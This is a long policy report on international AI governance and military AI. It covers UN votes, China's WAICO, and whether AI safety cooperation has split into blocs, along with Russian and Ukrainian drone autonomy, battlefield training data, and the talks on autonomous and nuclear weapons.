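European states voted the same way as Russia and China on the UN's 40-member scientific panel on the impact of AI. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes", according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). She also called the selection of members "non-transparent". The UN says three of its agencies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Two American and two Chinese experts got seats.

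The fear of authoritarian influence is reasonable in general, but it is a weak objection to this panel, which can only publish assessments. Refusing to take part could also increase the influence of the governments that stay. The American concern about the UN's mandate is more consistent with US decisions elsewhere. The United States had refused to sign in Paris over regulation, and it would accept the New Delhi text a week later because that text was voluntary.

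Ukraine abstained for a different reason. It supported the panel and had joined the EU's statement welcoming it, but it objected to Andrei Neznamov, the Russian expert on AI regulation and ethics, who works on AI ethics as a manager at Sber. Ukraine cited his close links with Russian institutions and a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject him without opposing the rest.

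The conflict of interest is real, because Sber wants to sell GigaChat abroad and would gain if the panel played down the risks of state-controlled AI. Ukraine also has obvious reasons to object to any nominee linked to the Russian state. But members serve in a personal capacity, Neznamov is one of 40 members, and others have commercial ties too. Wang Jian, one of the Chinese members, founded Alibaba's cloud business. The British delegate suggested that the panel publish its rules for using evidence and handling disagreements, which would guard against all of these conflicts.

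### Russia's own resolution in November

Nine months later, in late November 2026, the United States and the EU were on the same side when a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. The draft affirms the UN as a place to discuss non-military AI and supports the panel and the Dialogue.

According to RIA Novosti, Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy envoy, described the draft as non-political and said it called for preventing a few states and corporations from monopolising AI. He accused Western states of trying to delay decisions on sharing technology. Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper, reported that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and that China, India, Brazil and Egypt were among the countries that voted for it.

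Western objections were mostly about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. None of these delegations is reported to have opposed cooperation itself, though calling an objection procedural can also be a polite way to avoid backing a Russian text during a war.

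Russian media report 42 abstentions and EconoTimes reports 47, but EconoTimes gives the same figure for a trade vote that day and may have confused the two. Either way, many governments seem not to have wanted to choose a side. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poor countries to take part properly in the next Dialogue. The full Assembly is due to vote in December.

### BRICS and the World AI Cooperation Organization

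BRICS, whose members include Russia, China, India and Brazil, issued a statement on AI governance at its summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. Its leaders called for a central role for the UN, respect for national sovereignty, and wider access to technology for developing countries. They made few binding commitments, and their interests differ. India hosted an AI summit that many American companies attended, and the United Arab Emirates, another member, buys American chips for its data centres.

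China has gone further by creating an organisation with members and a headquarters. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Fudan University (2026) reports that seven more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed on 31 July. By November China counted 38 founding members, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026), a blog post summarising a Foreign Ministry briefing.

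Russia is a full founding member of the organisation. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed the decree accepting the agreement in November, and the Foreign Ministry then had to notify China, according to the Russian state television news service Vesti. It is unclear how much Russia will pay or how much influence it will have, but it is unlikely to be an equal partner because China proposed the organisation, hosts it and was the first to ratify the agreement.

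Sources describe WAICO's purpose differently depending on their politics. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) calls it an independent intergovernmental body that follows the UN Charter. The Russian newspaper Izvestia titled an online article about it "Russia and China created an AI alliance as a counterweight to the West". *Beijing offers countries of the Global South an alternative*, from Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, also treats it as a challenge to Western standards.

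So far, WAICO looks more like a development agency than an alliance. Its objectives, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), are to increase cooperation, improve access to AI and promote safe and ethical technology. At the conference that followed the signing, President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing, which suggests he did not see the organisation as a rival to the UN. WAICO has not announced a programme for testing dangerous capabilities, so for now it does not compete with the safety institutes.

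### Has safety work split along bloc lines?

The record is mixed:

| Forum | Russia | China | United States | EU | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Absent | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, 2024 | Absent | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Paris, 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Refused | Signed | Refused |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Reportedly signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
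| UN panel, February 2026 | For | For | Against | Members for | For |
| Russian draft, November 2026 | For | For | Against | Members against | Against |
| Institutes' network | Outside | Outside | Member | Member | Member |
| Council of Europe convention | Outside | Outside | Signed | Ratified | Signed |
| WAICO | Member | Member | Outside | Outside | Outside |

In the declarations and votes listed in the first six rows, the EU sided with the United States four times (Bletchley, Seoul, New Delhi and the November vote) and with China four times (Bletchley, Paris, New Delhi and the February vote). The United Kingdom sided with the United States five times. The United States and China agreed only twice. If there were two solid blocs, the EU would have sided with one of these two countries far more often than with the other.

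This simple count gives equal weight to a vague declaration and a disputed vote, although signing a declaration commits a government to very little. The forums in the last three rows involve more commitment, and states divide much more sharply over them. None has both the United States and China as members, and no EU country is known to have joined WAICO. Safety work has therefore mostly split into blocs in technical cooperation, but not in public diplomacy.

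Some countries belong to both sides. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024 and the WAICO agreement in 2026. Brazil and Indonesia signed the Bletchley Declaration and then helped found WAICO. Governments like these are choosing among offers of help more than between Washington and Moscow, and they can accept more than one offer.

Some states are also missing because they were excluded, and others because they declined to sign. Britain did not invite Russia to Bletchley, and the Council of Europe expelled it a day after Russia announced it was leaving. The United States chose not to sign in Paris, as did China in Seoul. Russia has also opposed some agreements, including the Pact for the Future, but on AI it has mostly joined the forums that would admit it. A government that declined to sign can do so at the next meeting, but Russia would need the consent of states that are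 arming Ukraine to enter the forums that exclude it.

### What Russia's absence costs

Russia trains no frontier models, so a Russian promise to test such models before release would change nothing today. The larger concern is that people in Russia could download models such as DeepSeek or Qwen, remove their safeguards, and misuse them.

Russian researchers can follow much of the work from outside the talks because it is public. The International AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley countries commissioned, is free online, and so is the British institute's description of RepliBench. Russia misses unpublished warnings, details of newly found jailbreaks and regular contact with the people who find them. If the British institute discovered that a popular open-weight model gave real help with a pathogen, it could alert the rest of the network within hours, but it has no similar channel to Moscow.

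The cost to everyone else depends on how dangerous misuse in Russia is compared with misuse elsewhere. Suppose that in each of several countries there is some chance p in a given year that somebody uses an open-weight model to cause a disaster, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If ten countries each carry a 1% risk, the total risk is about 9.6%. If nine of them cooperate and halve their risk, the total falls to 5.4%. Adding the tenth would lower it only a little further, to 4.9%. But if the tenth country's risk starts at 5%, the total is 9.2% without its cooperation and 6.8% if it also halves its risk.

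These numbers are invented, but they help separate two disagreements. The first is whether Russia is riskier than an average country. That seems likely given its war, its tolerance of criminal hackers who attack foreigners, and its military intelligence service's record of sabotage. The second is whether a seat at the talks would reduce that risk at all. A seat probably would not help if the state itself is the likely culprit.

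### Should Western states invite Russia?

The best argument for inviting Russia is that some dangers, such as epidemics, cross borders, and rivals have worked together on them before. In 1958, during the Cold War, the Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox. It later supplied large amounts of vaccine, and American and Soviet doctors helped eradicate the disease.

Supporters can also point to the UN, where the panel still functions with a Russian expert on it. A week before the Geneva meeting, the panel warned in a preliminary report that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. Excluding Russia from Western forums also gives it one more reason to rely on China's. But Brazil joined WAICO without being excluded from anything, and Russia would probably have joined even if it had been included.

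Opponents of including Russia also cite a precedent, the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972 before secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history. They argue that Russia could attend every meeting, learn how Western laboratories look for dangerous capabilities, and use that knowledge to build such capabilities or hide them.

Sanctions are another obstacle, because a joint test might need a permit under the EU's ban on AI services. Ukraine, which has been part of the summits since Bletchley, would also object strongly, as it did over Neznamov. Adding members can also weaken an agreement. The small group that met on Bletchley's second day agreed on government testing, whereas the more than 80 countries in New Delhi settled for voluntary principles.

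The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of participation, and a seat at a summit is much less sensitive than access to test results. Inviting Russia to a summit would reveal almost no technical information, though it would give Putin a diplomatic success. Admitting it to the institutes' network would be risky and bring few benefits while Russia has no comparable institute. A narrow arrangement for exchanging warnings about dangerous open-weight models would be easier to justify, and would need only a named office on each side.

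## How does the war in Ukraine affect military AI and talks to limit it?

The war has made small, cheap AI models common in both sides' weapons, and it has given Ukraine battlefield data that its allies want to use. It has also made limits on military AI harder to agree on. About 100 countries want binding rules on weapons that choose their own targets, but Russia, the United States and Israel oppose such rules, and Ukraine is developing these weapons.

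### American chips in Russian drones

*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a 2026 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, examines how Russia puts AI into its drones. It draws on Russian strategy documents, officials' statements and more than 150 Telegram channels, including closed groups linked to engineers who support the war. CSIS checked this material in interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and foreign experts on the Russian military. It used no classified information, so the study is a better guide to drones that Ukraine has captured than to secret Russian projects.

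For the hardware, CSIS used a database of more than 5,350 electronic parts that Ukrainian military intelligence had recovered from Russian weapons by January 2026. It picked out 705 drone components of the kinds that AI needs. American companies made more of them than those of any other country:

| Component | Number recovered | Share from US companies | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 122 | 69% | 84 |
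| Processors | 465 | 57% | 265 |
| Sensors | 118 | 38% | 45 |
| All | 705 | 56% | 394 |

Chinese companies made less than 9% of the parts CSIS counted, but CSIS also found that China is the main route by which Western chips reach Russia. CSIS sorted the parts by where each manufacturer has its headquarters, and it left out motors and batteries, which often come from China. The count includes every processor that could in theory run AI, so some of these chips may not be used for AI.

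Most of the parts are ordinary commercial electronics, and export controls on data-centre chips do little to stop this trade.

### How much Russian drones decide for themselves

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack a target without further human action. Most Russian drones that use AI do less than that.

The Molniya is a cheap attack drone made of foam and plywood. Volunteers designed it in garage workshops, and the state paid for mass production after the drone had worked at the front. An operator chooses the target. If jamming then cuts the radio link, a program on the drone follows the moving shape in the camera image and steers towards it. The program cannot tell a tank from a bus, and without the link the operator cannot call off the attack. According to CSIS, every version now in mass production has this program.

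In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 Lancets, a more sophisticated attack drone that costs about $50,000. A Molniya costs between $300 and $5,000. Even at $5,000 each, the Molniyas would have cost $11 million, compared with $20 million for the Lancets.

Russian claims about autonomy often go further than the evidence. A Lancet operator said an AI feature takes over in the final approach, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one strike on a naval drone thought a person had been steering. The manufacturer Kronshtadt has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no sign that it had delivered one.

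The V2U, a small attack drone, is the strongest candidate for full autonomy. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-phone modems, but those from October and November had no communication equipment, so nobody could have steered them after launch. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

The missing modem is good evidence that no operator was involved during the V2U's flight, but weaker evidence that the drone chose its own target, because somebody could have programmed a fixed destination before launch. The V2U does carry a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for AI, and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely used program that finds objects in images. The computer may also help the drone navigate without satellite signals.

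CSIS's most alarming example is a report that in May 2025 seven V2U drones left their planned route, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. The drones probably still had modems then, so an operator may have given the order.

### Why a drone's AI needs so little computing power

A language model has to deal with almost any subject. A model on a drone may only have to find vehicles in a picture, and it can be tiny by comparison. One of the smaller versions of YOLOv5 has about 7.2 million parameters, roughly one for every 93,000 in DeepSeek-V3. It needs about 16.5 billion operations to process an image. At 30 images a second, that is:

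(16.5 × 10⁹) × 30 ≈ 5 × 10¹¹ operations a second

Even the less powerful Jetson Orin modules are rated at tens of trillions of simple operations a second and use about as much electricity as a few LED bulbs. The drone can therefore run the model onboard, which it has to do because jamming would cut it off from a distant data centre.

Training is cheap too. Learning from an image takes roughly three times as much computation as processing it. Suppose a developer has 5 million labelled images and goes through them 100 times:

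3 × (16.5 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁶) × 100 ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations

This is about 130,000 times less compute than the training run for a model like DeepSeek-V3. A single H100 would finish in about 17 hours at the speed assumed earlier for large training runs. Image models use such a chip less efficiently, so a few days may be more realistic, but one smuggled GPU would still be enough.

A country far behind in frontier AI can still compete on the battlefield, because what it needs most are good images of targets, factories that can build drones by the thousand, and people who know how to use them. CSIS thinks training matters more than hardware. Russia's Rubicon centre, set up in August 2024, uses the same people as combat operators and instructors, and moves them along the front to teach new tactics. Ukrainian units noticed the difference when Russian drones began to target antennas and satellite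 terminals.

CSIS sees Russia's national AI strategy as a choice to apply existing technology rather than compete at the frontier, though Sber and Yandex have trained their own models.

The drone war gives some support to Putin's view that the most advanced AI no longer guarantees superiority, but only for drones. Larger models can help to plan operations, search intercepted messages and find flaws in an enemy's software, and a country several years behind in those tasks could be at a serious disadvantage.

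### Who may train on Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine's defence ministry has a platform, Avengers Labs, that holds about 5 million frames of battlefield video in which tanks, guns, soldiers and drones are labelled. Nobody could have bought such data before the war. Most of the frames come from DELTA, the system that Ukrainian forces use to follow the battle and coordinate their units.

A program trained on these frames checks more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and spots 70% of enemy targets in real time, according to *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The ministry does not give the false alarm rate, which matters just as much because a program can find most targets by also flagging many objects that are not targets.

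The ministry describes two common uses for the models. In one, the operator picks a target and the drone flies the last stretch by itself, much like a Molniya. In the other, the drone enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and follows its instructions. If those instructions include attacking, the drone is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition.

Ukrainian arms companies can train models on the platform under licence, and partner countries can join. Applicants are ineligible if they have owners or managers with ties to Russia, own businesses in Russia, are under sanctions or work in occupied territory.

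The United Kingdom became the first foreign country with access to the platform under an agreement of 24 August 2026. A month later, its defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). The companies must work inside a secure system and cannot download the frames. Ukraine also anonymises the data and releases it after a delay, to protect soldiers who are still fighting. Russia's State Lake, the government's pool of anonymised data, has a similar rule against copying data out.

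Germany signed a data agreement with Ukraine four months before the United Kingdom did. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine and Germany sign a memorandum on defence data exchange* calls it Ukraine's first such agreement with any partner. The agreement includes studying how German howitzers and air defences perform in combat, which helps Germany improve its weapons.

British plans for data from the war go beyond drones. A defence source told Janes that the United Kingdom was considering using the data to support decisions and identify targets. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* describes a pilot project that uses the data to help turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors, which would guard a British defence site against "protestors and hostile actors".

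In the same announcement, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, called the deal "AI sovereignty in practice". It will give British companies experience and better models, but Ukraine controls the data and could end their access.

Ukraine depends on foreigners as well. Its other training platform, Brave1 Dataroom, runs on software from the American company Palantir and holds images of aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones, according to *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. More than 100 Ukrainian companies were training models there by June 2026.

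In February 2023 Ukraine's government allowed DELTA to be stored abroad to protect it from missiles and cyberattacks, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Govt of Ukraine decides to introduce Delta system in Defense Forces*. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* reports that its servers are in foreign countries. *Cloud Capabilities and Obstacles to Adoption for NATO*, from the British defence institute RUSI, confirms only that DELTA runs on a public cloud and that Ukraine permits hosting abroad. It is unclear whether the Avengers frames are stored in the same place.

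Russian developers share such data less widely. Kronshtadt's Mushtra-E system retrains a drone's recognition software on images from the user's own aircraft, so neither the images nor the models go to anyone else. This reduces the risk of spying, but each user has fewer training images than a company working with the whole Avengers collection.

### Russia's conditions for talks

Russia says it is willing to discuss military AI, as long as the talks are held in a forum where nobody can outvote it. In a June 2026 working paper, it said the best place would be the group of government experts that meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, and its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. Russia would also accept the UN Disarmament Commission, which can only make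 recommendations, but it rejects a new UN working group, partly because the UN is short of money.

Russia says it is too early for new rules. The paper argues that countries have not agreed on a definition of AI, and that discussing bans before they do would be "premature". Russia had been blunter eight months earlier. Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that there were no convincing grounds for further restrictions. He argued that existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks and that AI weapons can be more accurate than human operators.

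Accuracy is a reasonable argument for some weapons, since a drone that hits the vehicle its operator chose may kill fewer bystanders than an artillery shell would. But the argument depends on what the drone is aimed at, and a Molniya drone that has lost the link to its operator follows a shape without being able to identify what it is.

Russia accepts human control in principle but wants each state to decide what that means. The June paper says control need not be direct and lists acceptable methods, including limiting the types of target, the area or the length of a mission, being able to switch the weapon off, and training its operators. If any one of these is enough, a V2U without a modem could count as under human control because someone chose where it would fly and for how long.

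The paper also contradicts itself. It calls reliability too subjective to include in the talks, then lists better reliability as a method of human control and praises AI for providing it.

### What other governments want

The American position on human control is fairly close to Russia's. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not require a person to approve every attack. The United States has long preferred voluntary standards to a treaty. In February 2023 it launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, with commitments such as testing weapons thoroughly and training the people who use them. Almost 60 countries had endorsed it by late 2024, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Ukraine, but not Russia or China.

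European governments disagree about how to regulate autonomous weapons. Austria has led the campaign for a treaty. France and Germany have proposed banning weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulating the rest, while the United Kingdom thinks existing law is enough.

Ukraine depends on countries that want limits on military AI, but its defence ministry aims to put AI and computer vision on every frontline drone as fast as possible, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Ukraine reportedly abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in 2024. It has fewer soldiers than Russia, so it has an interest in weapons that need fewer operators.

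Many of these governments also meet at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both backed a short call to action. About 60 countries endorsed a fuller document in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the summit's document. They included Ukraine, the United Kingdom, France and Germany, but not the United States or China.

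The Dutch hosts did not invite Russia to the first summit. In its June paper, Russia calls the meetings "destructive", arguing that a small circle agrees on standards and expects everyone else to adopt them. Vorontsov had complained that most UN members were not taking part. At A Coruña, 108 of the 193 members were indeed absent, but the 85 countries that attended are too many to call a small circle. Russia's complaint about its own exclusion is more convincing, since rules for AI weapons will achieve little if one of the main users of those weapons has no say in them.

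### Where Washington and Moscow voted alike

General Assembly resolutions do not bind anyone, but the votes show how positions have changed:

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against |
| Military AI, 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 | For | Against |
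| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Against |

In 2025, a further UN resolution on military AI set up three days of talks for 2026. The United States voted against it with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

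The United States and Russia voted differently on all three resolutions from 2023 and 2024, but the same way on all three from 2025. Russia kept its position, while the United States changed sides after President Trump returned to office. The US delegation said the military AI text could lead to an unwelcome system of global governance, and it made a similar argument against the UN's scientific panel on AI two months later. Russia wants a veto over the result of UN talks but does not object to the talks themselves.

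Their opposition has not reduced support among other states. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports more supporters than the 156 states that voted for the 2025 text in committee.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what should follow years of expert talks. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that a dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the opening. This matches Russia's position in its June paper that outside groups should have no more than an advisory role.

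At talks that ended on 21 November, members agreed to spend up to two years developing new rules but left open whether the rules would be binding, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules. Reuters says Russian opposition weakened the result, and also names the United States and Israel as opponents.

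Some European governments may have been less keen on a binding treaty than they appeared. BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a very short summary of a Guardian article, also lists the United Kingdom, France and Germany among the countries that resisted one. If this is right, Russia took most of the blame for an outcome that suited several Western armies.

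Supporters of a treaty could give up on consensus and negotiate without the countries that object. Governments did this in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. The mine treaty has more than 160 members and made the weapon much less acceptable, but Russia and the United States never joined. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have recently left it because of the threat from Russia. The same countries could leave a treaty on autonomous weapons that didn't include Russia, or never join it, but a treaty that Russia would accept may contain very little.

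### Human control of nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and China's President Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle. Russia has made no equivalent public promise, and its June paper does not mention nuclear weapons.

The 2025 resolution called on all nuclear states to keep "human control and oversight" over these systems. According to the United Nations, nine states voted against it: Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The United States, the United Kingdom and France had already promised to keep human control.

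The vote shows how reluctant these governments are to turn their promise into an international rule, but not that they want AI to launch missiles. A government can keep a promise it worded itself and still refuse to let other states set conditions for its most secret systems. The United States had already dropped a commitment on nuclear weapons from its political declaration between the first version, in February 2023, and the final one that November.

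Russia plans to use AI in its strategic nuclear forces under its 2027–2036 weapons programme. The Jamestown Foundation worries that this could include experiments with nuclear command. It could also mean using AI for maintenance, navigation or detecting incoming missiles.

Even an AI system that only advises could be dangerous. If it wrongly reported an attack and a president had ten minutes to respond, a human would still make the decision, but based on the system's mistake. To address this risk, a promise of human control would need to cover warning systems as well as the launch order. The wording of the American, British and French promise covers both, because it includes the steps that inform a decision, but outsiders cannot check whether the three countries keep it.
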